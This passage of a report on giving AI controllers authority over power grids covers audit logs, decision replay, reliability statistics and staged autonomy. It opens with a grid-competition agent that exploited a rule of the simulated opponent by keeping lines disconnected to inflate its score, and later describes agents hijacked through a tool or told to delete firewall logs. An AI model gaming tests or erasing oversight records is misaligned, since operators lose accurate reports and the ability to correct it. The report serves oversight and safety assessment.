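The agent succeeded partly because of a rule in the test. The simulated opponent cancelled an attack on a region if one of the region's vulnerable lines was already out of service, so the agent deliberately kept such lines disconnected. In 764 local runs, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed scenarios from 679 to 706. A real storm could still hit a region with a line out of service, and the disconnected lines would leave the grid with less spare capacity. An operator who sees a high completion rate should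 ask which conditions the test left out.

The agent also relied on outdated information about the network. Because of how the competition's platform worked, its estimates of how power would shift between lines always used the layout from the start of the scenario. It still did well, perhaps because it tested most of its proposals in a simulation of the current network.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues also trained models to predict which actions would keep the grid running roughly 3 to 17 hours after a line failure. These models scored between 0.57 and 0.61, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting trouble a few minutes ahead therefore looks much more promising than predicting how an action will turn out hours later, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

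### Language models with unreliable reports

*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested five small open language models on restoring power after a fault. The models read meter data, customers' calls and signals from fault indicators, then chose which switches to operate in a simulation. Each of 800 cases came in five versions, one with complete and accurate reports and four with missing or unreliable ones. A score of 0 meant the model did as well as the best plan found, and 1 meant it did no better than taking no action.

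Every model matched the best plan in at least half of its runs. Average scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.06 to 0.10 with accurate reports and from 0.09 to 0.17 with the worst reports. But in the worst 5% of runs, all the models scored above 0.8, which means they achieved little or nothing. When reports were unreliable, an idealised version of conventional restoration software beat the best language model by 0.054 to 0.089.

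Poor information explains only part of this. When Subrahmanyam and Choudhary gave the models the true state of the network, three improved slightly and two did slightly worse. More capable models might use the information better, but size alone did not predict performance here, since a 7-billion-parameter model beat ones with 14 and 24 billion.

A separate safety check blocked 15,706 proposed actions, 96.4% of which would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment. This is strong evidence for an independent check, but the check in the simulation always had the true state of the network. At Eastmere, a check using the old network map would have approved the setpoint of 121 volts. The test of old data was also mild, because the simulation labelled readings as 45 minutes old but generated them from the current state.

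### Whether anyone can recognise a new kind of crisis

Sharma and Pursiainen doubt that better technology can eliminate surprises. People know about some risks without understanding them, overlook others that are visible and cannot imagine the rest. In some crises, cause and effect become clear only afterwards, and in others they never do. An AI system in such conditions may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Developers cannot include a crisis that nobody can imagine in the training data, calibration cases or tests.

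This argument is strong, but a detector can react to a crisis without identifying it. A protective relay disconnects a line when the current is too high, whether a tree or a digger caused the fault. Similarly, the outputs of five models can diverge in a situation that none of their designers imagined. The argument fully applies to surprises that leave the readings looking normal, such as an unrecorded switch, a drifting meter or an attacker who replays yesterday's data. It also applies to events that leave no time for a warning, like the sudden line losses in the 2021 competition.

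Eastmere should therefore set its envelope assuming that detection will sometimes fail. With the 300 extra customers, the lowest permitted setpoint could give the last customer as little as 110 volts, 3 volts below the worst case on the normal line. Eastmere has to calculate the worst voltage for every layout a crew could create, including those the controller might not detect. If 110 volts for a few hours is unacceptable, Eastmere needs a higher minimum setpoint or more meters.

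A good record of detecting unfamiliar conditions does little to justify widening the controller's range of setpoints, because that range limits the harm when detection fails. The record better supports letting the controller work in one more known condition. For example, Eastmere could let it act in one alternative layout once the control system reliably reports that layout and engineers have calibrated the forecasts for it and calculated the worst voltage that could result. Feeder switching should still need approval however well the detector performs.

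## Auditability and reconstructing a decision afterwards

Suppose Eastmere's controller was already acting under supervision on the winter evening after the crew moved 300 customers onto its line, so no operator approved the setpoint of 121 volts. The next morning, the company downloads customers' meter readings and finds that one household received 113 volts at 17:30, which is below the legal minimum.

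The engineer who investigates was at home at the time, so she needs to find out what information the controller had, what it did, which software version was running and who had given it permission to act. To tell whether the controller caused the problem, she also has to estimate what the household's voltage would have been if the controller had acted differently.

### Why higher autonomy depends on the record

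While operators approve every change, Eastmere can ask them what happened, and their rejections show where the controller goes wrong. Once operators only supervise, nobody judges most of the controller's decisions individually, so the records become the main evidence for deciding whether to give it more authority. Before letting it work in a second line arrangement, managers will want to know how accurate its forecasts were in storms and whether it stopped when the arrangement changed. They can find out only if the records show when storms and changes in the arrangement occurred.

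Eastmere can't rely much on other companies' experience either. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Only two could change anything in the services they managed, and neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in real operation.

The record also helps a company assign responsibility. In their 2025 principles, CISA and ASD's ACSC say that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety, even where AI is involved. The person responsible for the household's low voltage could be the crew leader who did not report the switching, or the manager who accepted a stopping condition that depended on such reports. The record can show what each knew, but the company still has to decide who was at fault. Regulators also need the whole record, which they did not get when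 the robotaxi company Cruise gave them an incomplete account of a 2023 crash.

### One complete record

This is the controller's record for the decision that preceded the low voltage:

| Field | Entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Record 30,217; 14 January, 17:05:00.120 UTC | Puts the decision in order with other events |
| Identity | AI voltage controller, substation 4 | Separates its commands from those of operators and conventional automation |
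| Versions | Model 3.2, settings file 17, network map of 6 January | Identifies what to restore for a replay |
| Permission | Supervised action, operating envelope 5, signature of the head of network operations | Shows who allowed it to act, and within what limits |
| Measurements | Setpoint 120.25 volts; far-end meter 115.5 volts at 17:04:10; 200 other readings attached | Shows the information it had |
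| Context | Normal line arrangement, last confirmed at 08:00; no crew at work, checked at 17:04; weather forecast from 16:00 | Shows how old that information was |
| Forecast for 17:30 | Last customer at 115.25 volts without a change and 116 with it, give or take 0.7 | Preserves the forecast from before anyone knew the result |
| Checks | Physical model predicts 116 to 121 volts for all customers; size and rate of change within limits | Shows whether the safeguards ran |
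| Command | Raise the setpoint to 121 volts | Shows what it tried to do |
| Equipment response | New setpoint in force at 17:05:01, according to the regulator's own log | Confirms that the command took effect |
| People | Operator 12 on duty; change on display from 17:05:01; no intervention | Shows who could have stopped it |
| Result at 17:30 | Far-end meter 115.4 volts | Tests the forecast |
| Fingerprints | This record and the previous one | Reveals later alterations |

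The controller acted because, with no change, the forecast voltage range would have extended down to 114.55 volts, below the operating envelope's minimum of 115.

The clue to what went wrong is in the context field, which shows that the controller was using a line arrangement last confirmed at 08:00. The crew operated the switch at 15:20, according to its notes. The result field shows no problem because the far-end meter is at the old end of the line and the household is beyond it. An engineer with only the commands and meter readings would have found nothing unusual.

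With the attached readings, a record is about 20 kilobytes. Ten substations produce 1,051,200 records a year, or about 21 gigabytes. Eastmere could keep records for three years, well beyond the six months that EU law requires for high-risk systems. Those records would take up 63 gigabytes and fit on a memory card, so storage costs are no reason to leave out fields.

### Synchronised clocks and the 2003 blackout

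Suppose the log shows that the far-end meter stopped reporting at 17:04:57 and the controller changed the setpoint three seconds later. The controller appears to have violated one of its stopping conditions. But if the metering system's clock was ten seconds slow, the meter actually failed at 17:05:07, after the setpoint change, and the controller operated correctly.

Investigators faced this problem on a much larger scale after 14 August 2003, when a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The two governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, whose final report, *August 14th Blackout* (April 2004), describes how investigators put more than 800 events in order, including the loss of power lines and generators. Most of these events happened between 16:06 and 16:12.

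Many recorders had timestamped their data, but their owners had not set the clocks to a common standard. According to ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid*, records of some simultaneous events differed by as much as seven minutes. Most of the events took place within six minutes, so an effect could appear in the records well before its cause. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, attributed the differences to uncalibrated clocks and backlogged recording computers.

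The investigators gathered over 10,000 files containing more than 20 gigabytes of data, about as much as Eastmere's controller would record in a year. They needed four weeks to publish a first timeline, which described the main events but not their causes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force judged that synchronised recorders would have made the work significantly faster and easier. Some data did not exist because some grid operators had not recorded whether particular generators were running or how much they produced.

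NERC (2004) had already recommended in February that companies install more synchronised recorders "as needed". The Task Force wanted regulators to require GPS-synchronised recorders at every type of facility whose data an investigation might need. It also asked for a minimum retention period for data from automation systems.

NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring Equipment Installation and Data Reporting* (2006) made some of this a reliability standard. Owners of transmission lines and power stations that needed recorders under regional rules had to keep the recorders' clocks within two milliseconds of universal time. They had to keep data from each disturbance retrievable for ten days and, for events that the regional body identified, archive the data for at least three years. They had up to four years to install the equipment. NERC (2014) kept the two-millisecond limit in a proposed replacement.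 A newer standard covers solar farms, batteries and other sources that connect through inverters. Henry's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* reports that it had been approved by July 2025.

The 2006 standard covers what equipment did, such as when a breaker opened and what the voltage was, but does not require a record of what data software used or which version was running. Eastmere's local lines are mostly outside NERC's authority, so the company has to write its own rule. PNNL, a US government laboratory, lists a time precision of one second for control-room applications and one millisecond for recording events (PNNL, 2018). One second is enough for a controller that acts every five minutes, but the recorders on protective relays need one-millisecond precision.

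### Identity and protection against alteration

If an AI controller used an operator's login, the log would attribute the controller's mistakes to the operator. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want AI decisions logged under an identity distinct from those of users and other machines. In their guidance on agents, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic key, so that another program can't easily impersonate it.

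A separate identity does not prove that a command was legitimate. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an invented company whose purchasing agent has broad access to contracts and payments. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and makes payments with the agent's permissions. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The record must therefore also show where each request came from.

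An agent may also delete the evidence. In another example from the same guidance, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise operators to give agents no write access to logs and to hold any request to delete records until a person reviews it. Eastmere's controller can send each record to a separate server that accepts new entries but does not let the controller change old ones. Results and equipment responses arrive later as linked entries.

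Fingerprints protect the log against people who have access to the server. A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a record's contents, and changing even one digit of the record produces a different code. Each record includes the fingerprint of the previous record. If someone changes the setpoint in record 30,217, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in record 30,218. Someone with access could also recalculate every later fingerprint, so Eastmere should send the latest one to an outside auditor each day.

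This method reveals later changes to a record, but it can't show that the record was accurate when it was written. To check that, Eastmere needs the regulator's own log and the meter's stored readings, which it should collect by a route that doesn't pass through the controller.

### Version control and replay

To replay a decision, engineers restore the software, settings and network map that were in use and run them again on the recorded inputs. Eastmere therefore has to keep every version of all three that it puts into service. This is ordinary practice in software companies, but the Task Force found failures of version control, upgrading and rollback in the systems some grid operators used to run their networks in 2003. A model that keeps learning in service adds to the number of versions, because the company needs a saved copy for every change.

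The engineer should first replay the decision of 14 January without changing anything. If the result is 121 volts, the record probably includes everything that mattered. If it is 120.5, something that influenced the decision is missing from the record.

She can then correct the line arrangement and run the replay again. This time the controller stops because the line is not in its normal arrangement, and the fallback sets 122 volts. The line lost 8 volts that evening, so the household would have had about 114, just within the legal limit. A fixed setpoint of 122 volts with no AI would have given the same result. The controller's action therefore made the voltage illegal, but only because nobody had reported the switch.

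Replaying a whole evening is harder because a different setpoint at 17:05 would have changed the meter readings at 17:10. The recorded readings no longer apply, so engineers need a simulation of the line. A team of about 40 people built one of the grid for the investigation of the 2003 blackout. Once it matched the recorded conditions, the investigators could test whether disconnecting some customers early would have stopped the blackout from spreading. They also found that earlier planning models had often underestimated how much reactive power customers' equipment was drawing. Drawing reactive power lowers the voltage. If Eastmere's simulation contains a similar error, its estimate of what would have happened will also be wrong.

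Eastmere can also run a new version of the controller on last year's records before installing it. Zhao and colleagues rate this kind of test above one on artificial data, because the incidents are real, but below a comparison in live operation. One reason it ranks below live comparison is that engineers who know which evenings went badly may adjust the new version to suit those evenings. Eastmere should withhold the records of some difficult evenings from the people who develop the controller.

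### Why replay is harder for language-model agents

A fixed forecasting model normally gives the same output for the same inputs. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that language-model agents may take different actions even when prompts appear identical, because of random variation in the model, differences in the text it works from, or changes in its environment.

Suppose Eastmere tests an agent that plans how to restore supply after a storm, and one night it proposes closing switch 7 onto a damaged line. Engineers run the same case 100 times, and the agent proposes closing the switch in 70 of the runs. When they correct an error in the network map, it does so in only five runs. The error was probably a major cause, but the engineers can't be sure that it decided the outcome that night. They need the original model for this test, so a utility that uses a vendor's hosted model should make sure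 its contract guarantees access to old versions.

Eastmere should also save every model output and every result from the model's tools, so that an auditor can follow what happened step by step without running the model again. However, agents can start other agents and pass tasks along chains that operators can't always see, and tools may work outside the part of the system that the company monitors. If one agent locates the fault, another plans the switching and a third sends the commands, the third agent's log may show only that it carried out its instructions correctly, and the mistake could be in the first agent's log.

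ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a single log for all exchanges between agents. They also want a record of every grant of authority from one agent to another, with an expiry time. Eastmere could add a case number that stays with the task from the first alarm to the last command.

These logs are large because they include long chains of reasoning and the documents the agent read. At two megabytes per decision, an agent that made decisions as often as the voltage controller would produce about 2.1 terabytes a year, 100 times as much as the controller. Eastmere could afford the storage, but the agencies point out that much of the material is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight, which makes the important parts harder to find. Saving each manual once and referring to it by its fingerprint would remove some of the repetition.

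### Actions can be checked more fully than reasons

Zhao and colleagues want the record of an investigation to separate observed facts, each with a source and a time, from inferences, each with a stated uncertainty. In Eastmere's record, the far-end reading of 115.5 volts is an observed fact, and the forecast of 116 volts is an inference.

Engineers can check most of the record of actions against independent sources. The regulator's log shows whether the setpoint changed, the meter's memory shows what it measured, the fingerprint of the installed software shows which version was running, and the signed operating envelope shows what the controller was allowed to do.

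A record of reasons is harder to verify than a record of actions, although rerunning a decision with one input changed can test some of the reasons. A log of a language model's written reasoning proves only that the model produced those words at that time. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest software that flags differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. Such software would catch an agent that wrote it would only read the network map but then sent a switching command.

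People's explanations can also be unreliable, but investigators have more ways to test them. After the 2003 blackout, they interviewed control-room staff and compared the accounts with transcripts of recorded phone calls. If investigators ask a language model the next day why it chose switch 7, it generates new text that may have little to do with the original decision.

Eastmere should therefore base any decision to expand the controller's authority on its actions and their results. If the company has plausible explanations for 10,000 decisions but no record of the voltages that followed, it has very little evidence that the controller works.

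### Whether anyone will read the logs

Critics of detailed logging say companies collect records nobody reads. At two minutes each, Eastmere's 1,051,200 annual records would take about 35,000 hours to read, or the work of 20 full-time staff. The company clearly won't do that. An unread log is still useful after an accident, but it won't reveal a fault that is slowly getting worse.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend combining human review with automated analysis. They would give priority to cases where a safeguard intervened or a person refused an action, but they don't say how many other records to read. Eastmere can have software check every record for missing fields, unapproved versions and commands that don't match the regulator's log. People then read a selection each month:

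| Type of decision | Decisions in 30 days | Records that people read | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal voltage, blocked command or operator intervention | 60 | All 60 | 20 hours |
| Storm or other difficult conditions | 1,440 | 300 at random | 15 hours |
| Everything else | 84,900 | 300 at random | 15 hours |

The 50 hours are about a third of one person's working month. Eastmere samples storms separately because 600 records chosen at random from the whole month would include only about ten from a storm.

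If reviewers find no errors in 300 random records, Eastmere can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the decisions in that group contain an error the reviewers would recognise. If 1% were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. But 1% of 84,900 is 849 decisions a month. If an error affects one decision in 10,000, the sample has only a 3% chance of including one. Random sampling can therefore reveal common faults, but Eastmere has to rely on the automatic triggers to find rare and serious ones.

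The triggers must also work when the company's records are wrong. On 14 January, the network map still placed the household on the neighbouring line. Software that searched for illegal voltages only among the controller's own customers would have missed the household. Eastmere should therefore search all customers' meters and then check nearby lines.

Someone outside the team that runs the controller should choose the sample and add a few records with deliberate errors to test how carefully the reviewers read. If the reviewers catch only eight in ten of those, finding no other errors in a sample of 300 shows that the error rate is below about 1.25%, rather than 1%.

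## How much operating experience justifies the next step

The arithmetic behind Eastmere's sample of 300 records also limits what a whole pilot can prove. If the voltage controller runs at one substation for 90 days without a failure, making one decision every five minutes, the pilot contains 25,920 decisions.

A failure here is a decision that takes a customer's voltage outside the legal range when another permitted setpoint would have kept it inside.

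### The rule of three

Assume that the controller has the same probability of failing, p, at every decision, and that one decision has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one decision without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers then look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 5% stroke of luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

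p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were above that bound, n trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because calculating that probability requires some belief about the controller before the trials.

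For the pilot, the bound is 3/25,920, or 1 in 8,640. The controller makes 105,120 decisions a year at one substation, so a pilot with no failures is compatible with up to about 12 failures a year there. The same rate would mean about 120 a year across Eastmere's ten substations, and over 240 at a company with twenty. The real number may be zero, but the pilot can't show that. One failure during the pilot would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 19 failures a year at one substation.

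| Failure rate to rule out | Failures a year at that rate, one substation | Clean decisions needed | Time at one substation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 105 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 30,000 | 104 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 300,000 | 2.9 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 3,000,000 | 28.5 years |

Twelve failures a year may be tolerable for voltage settings, because the operating envelope keeps each error within one volt of the legal range on the normal line. But an error in feeder switching can be fatal. If Eastmere switched feeders 400 times a year for ten years without an accident, the upper bound on the rate of fatal errors would be 3 in 4,000 switches, which still allows about one every three years.

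### Storms and repeated mistakes

The 1-in-8,640 figure is an average over mostly quiet days. If storms occur 1% of the time, only about 259 of the pilot's decisions came during storms, and the bound for storms is about 1.2%.

Even that is too generous, because the decisions are not independent. A controller that misjudges a storm at 14:00 will probably misjudge it again at 14:05, using the same weather forecast and faulty meter. The 259 decisions cover less than 22 hours, perhaps two storms. If each storm counts as one trial, two storms without a failure rule out only failure rates above 78% per storm. If each day of the pilot counts as one trial, the upper bound is about 12 bad days a year, each of which could contain dozens of bad decisions.

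*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for correlation between tests by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that the software fails again right after a failure. A utility without a statistician can count storms or days instead of decisions, which is cruder but avoids the worst of the error.

### Why more testing brings diminishing returns

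Some systems need failure rates far below anything in the table. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for equipment on airliners. They calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, should put the chance of it running for a further time t without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 90 failure-free days, the chance of another 90 is therefore 50%, and the chance of a failure-free year is about 20%. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion failure-free hours first, or about 114,000 years.

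Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the common ones appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold as engineers removed faults, from 289 to 1,054 units, while the amount of testing grew nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

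A fix can also introduce a new fault of any severity, so strictly, a new version of the controller's model starts with no operating experience. If a vendor updates the model every quarter, no version accumulates much more than 26,000 decisions at one substation, and the bound never falls below about 1 in 8,800, however many years the product has been in service.

A vendor may cite its other customers as evidence that its system will work. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Nine successful installations elsewhere would give Eastmere a 10 in 11 chance of success, or 91%, provided its network resembles the other nine, but nobody has a good measure of that resemblance for software.

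People have often cited Littlewood and Strigini's work for a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having proposed one. The limit depends on the system, the testing budget and what engineers already know about similar systems.

### How far driverless cars have to drive

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

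| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileages in the last row give the cars an 80% chance of passing if they really are 20% better. If they were only 5% better, the test for deaths would require 215 billion miles. A small improvement is therefore much harder to prove than a large one, and a utility that expects its controller to be slightly better than its operators should not expect a trial to confirm it.

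Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot show that self-driving cars are safe through test-driving alone before selling them. They recommend simulation, pilot studies, and rules that regulators revise at scheduled reviews as evidence accumulates. They also point out that the human benchmark has changed since 1994, when the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Eastmere's benchmark would also become outdated if it compared the controller with last year's operators and then installed more meters.

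### Adding what engineers knew before the trial

Engineers usually know something about a system before its trial begins. Eastmere has surrounded its controller with fixed limits and a physical model of the line, so it already has reason to expect few failures. Bayesian methods express such an expectation as probabilities and update them as results arrive. When failures are rare, however, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and engineers can easily assume more than anyone knows when choosing them.

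Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this risk. Engineers state only the part of their belief that they can defend. Of all the starting probabilities that fit that statement, the method then uses those that give the least favourable answer. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proved that the least favourable case puts all the probability on two failure rates.

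Suppose Eastmere wants 95% confidence that the controller fails in no more than 1 in 100,000 decisions, or about one failure a year at one substation. Before the trial, its engineers are 90% sure that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 10 million.

1. The least favourable case is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 100,000.
2. The controller makes 75,500 decisions without a failure, which takes 262 days. The chance of such a run is 99.2% at the lower rate and 47.0% at the higher one.
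3. Multiplying each by its starting probability gives 0.9 × 0.992 = 0.893 and 0.1 × 0.470 = 0.047.
4. The confidence that the controller meets the target is 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%.

The rule of three would require 2.9 years for the same target. But if the engineers had been only 10% sure beforehand, they would need almost five years. Zhao, Robu and colleagues' calculation for driverless cars shows the same pattern. Strong prior confidence reduced the 275 million miles to 69 million, while weak prior confidence raised the figure to 476 million.

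Most of Eastmere's 95% confidence therefore comes from the 90% it started with. The 90-day pilot alone would have raised that confidence only to 92%. Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggest that prior confidence can come from safety subsystems simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. This is reasonable, but engineers can be 90% sure and still be wrong, as Eastmere's might have been before the unrecorded switch.

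The method also depends on the quality of the log. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that logs recording failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Eastmere's stopping rule can fail by stopping when nothing is wrong or by carrying on when something is wrong, and a log that counts both together could hide failures of the second, dangerous type.

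These methods can be used more modestly, to predict only a short way ahead. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a developer deploys a few vehicles, claims only that they will probably run without failure for a limited period, and uses each failure-free period to support a stronger claim. This keeps the risk small while there is little evidence. At Eastmere, a quarter without failure at one substation would be an argument for another quarter there, or for adding a second substation, but not for running ten substations indefinitely.

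### Getting evidence sooner

Running the system at ten substations would produce 3 million decisions in under three years instead of 28.5. But if all ten run the same model and one storm covers them all, Eastmere learns how the model handles only one storm. Sites with different weather, customers and equipment would provide more evidence than similar ones.

Shadow mode lets Eastmere use all ten before the controller acts at any of them. In 90 days it would collect 259,200 proposals. Engineers could check whether the controller correctly forecast what the voltage would be without a change, how often it proposed something outside its limits, and whether it stopped when a crew rearranged the line.

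Operators running an AI system in shadow mode cannot observe the effect of its proposals, because nobody carries them out. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar problem with a safety monitor that makes a car brake. If no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, and analysts have to estimate what would have happened without it, using a model that could be wrong. Shadow mode also hides feedback, so a controller that would raise the voltage too far and then lower it too far may look steady because the real voltage never responds to it.

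Zhao and colleagues treat shadow operation as evidence that people use a system, but not as evidence that outcomes improved. To measure outcomes, Eastmere could let the controller act on randomly chosen days, use the fixed setpoint of 122 volts on the others, and compare customers' voltages between the two sets of days.

Simulation is faster still. At a hundredth of a second per decision, 3 million decisions take a little over eight hours, and engineers can include a thousand different storms. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very large tests feasible, but the doubt is then whether the test software reproduces reality and judges the results correctly. Failures in simulation are still useful because engineers can investigate each one.

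Near misses provide evidence sooner than serious failures because they are more common. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor collisions happen much more often than severe ones, so developers need fewer miles to measure their rate. For Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor events. Eastmere could count decisions that leave a customer within half a volt of the legal limit. This works only for failures that follow near misses, and an unrecorded change to the line may cause a failure without one.

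The number of times operators intervene is an unreliable measure of safety. Zhao, Robu and colleagues warn against treating fewer takeovers by human drivers as evidence of greater safety, because drivers may also become slower to step in as they come to trust better software.

Independent protection shortens the wait the most, because the controller doesn't have to be as reliable on its own. Suppose Eastmere will accept a dangerous overvoltage in no more than 1 in 10 million decisions. Showing that the controller alone meets this limit takes 30 million decisions without a dangerous error, or 285 years at one substation. If a separate device fails to act at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed, the controller can make a dangerous error in up to 1 in 10,000 decisions. Showing that both meet these rates takes 30,000 decisions without a dangerous error, about 104 days, plus 3,000 successful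 tests of the device under varied conditions.

The multiplication is valid only if the controller and the device fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for any program. A device with its own sensor and a fixed threshold has less in common with a learned model than a second learned model would. Draft guidance for British nuclear plants in 1991 told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further safety had to come from separate equipment.

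### What Waymo's mileage supports

Waymo has logged enough driverless miles, partly under permits that California granted in stages, to support some claims firmly. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles to the end of January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers, matched by vehicle type, road type and place.

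Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell significantly. None of the 11 crash types increased significantly, although for rare types there may have been too few crashes to detect an increase.

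*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that an earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes. With more miles accumulated, the 2025 study was the first to reach statistical conclusions about more serious outcomes. Separate research using insurance claims also found large reductions, so an error in the crash reports is a less likely explanation. Outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage.

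Even with no deaths in 56.7 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, almost five times the human average that RAND used. Waymo had passed 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, but even with no deaths over that distance, the bound would still be 1.4 per 100 million, above that average. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, but this category combines deaths with more common outcomes. RAND's figure is also a national average, which may be the wrong comparison for city streets.

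Quartz (2026) reports analysts' reservation that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo has also updated its software over time, so its injury figures cover successive versions. Regulators can reasonably conclude from these figures that the service has reduced injuries where it operates, but they have much less evidence about how it would perform on a snowy rural road.

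### A criterion written before the trial

Eastmere should write down what would justify the next step before it sees any results. Otherwise, managers can change what counts as a failure, leave out a bad week or repeat the trial until the controller passes. A controller that is just bad enough that it should be rejected has a 5% chance of passing a trial based on the rule of three. If Eastmere runs the trial ten times, the chance that the controller passes at least once is 40%.

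| Item | Eastmere's entry |
|---|---|
| Step requested | From action after approval to supervised action, for voltage settings at one substation |
| Conditions covered | Normal line arrangement, no storm |
| Definition of a failure | A proposal that would take any customer outside 114 to 126 volts when another permitted setpoint would not, even if an operator rejected it |
| Highest acceptable rate | One day in 90 with a failure, about four a year |
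| Reason for that rate | The operating envelope keeps each error within one volt of the legal range |
| Evidence required | 270 days without a failure, including at least 60 in winter and 60 in summer |
| Where to look for failures | Every customer's meter, including those on neighbouring lines |
| Software | One version throughout, and a new version restarts the count |
| Attempts allowed | Two, with the cause of the first failure found and corrected in between |
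| Who counts | An engineer outside the team that runs the controller |
| Who decides | The head of network operations |

Eastmere counts days rather than decisions because decisions made five minutes apart are too similar to treat as independent. Days are not fully independent, since a wrong map can last for weeks, but they are a better unit. Allowing a second attempt raises the chance of passing a controller that fails one day in 90 from 5% to almost 10%. Eastmere accepts this because the errors are small, but it should not do so for a function that could injure someone.

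The criterion excludes storms because Eastmere can't collect enough storm data. To show that the controller fails in fewer than one storm in ten, Eastmere would need 29 storms without a failure, which would take about four years at roughly seven 12-hour storms a year. Until then, the line switches to the fixed setpoint of 122 volts during storms, and the controller keeps running in shadow mode so that each storm adds to the count.

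## How operators have widened AI authority in stages

Eastmere's criterion covers one step, from approval to supervised action at a single substation. Google, a chemical plant in Japan, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi and several telecom operators have already taken comparable steps with working equipment.

A company can give an AI system more authority, run it for longer, add functions or install it at more sites. Each change exposes the system to new conditions, such as different weather during a longer run or different equipment at a new site. To judge a case, a reader also needs to know what evidence the company had before making the change, what would have limited the damage if the AI had failed, and who reported the result.

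### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out by hand. By August 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres while operators supervised. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes no intermediate stage where operators approved individual commands.

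The operators had asked for the change. They had learned from the recommendations, for instance, to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Eastmere has a similar reason to want automation, since approvals at ten substations would take 48 hours of staff time a day. A heavy workload explains why people want automation but isn't evidence that it is safe. The operators' decisions on the recommendations could have provided such evidence, but Gamble and Gao don't report how many the operators rejected or why.

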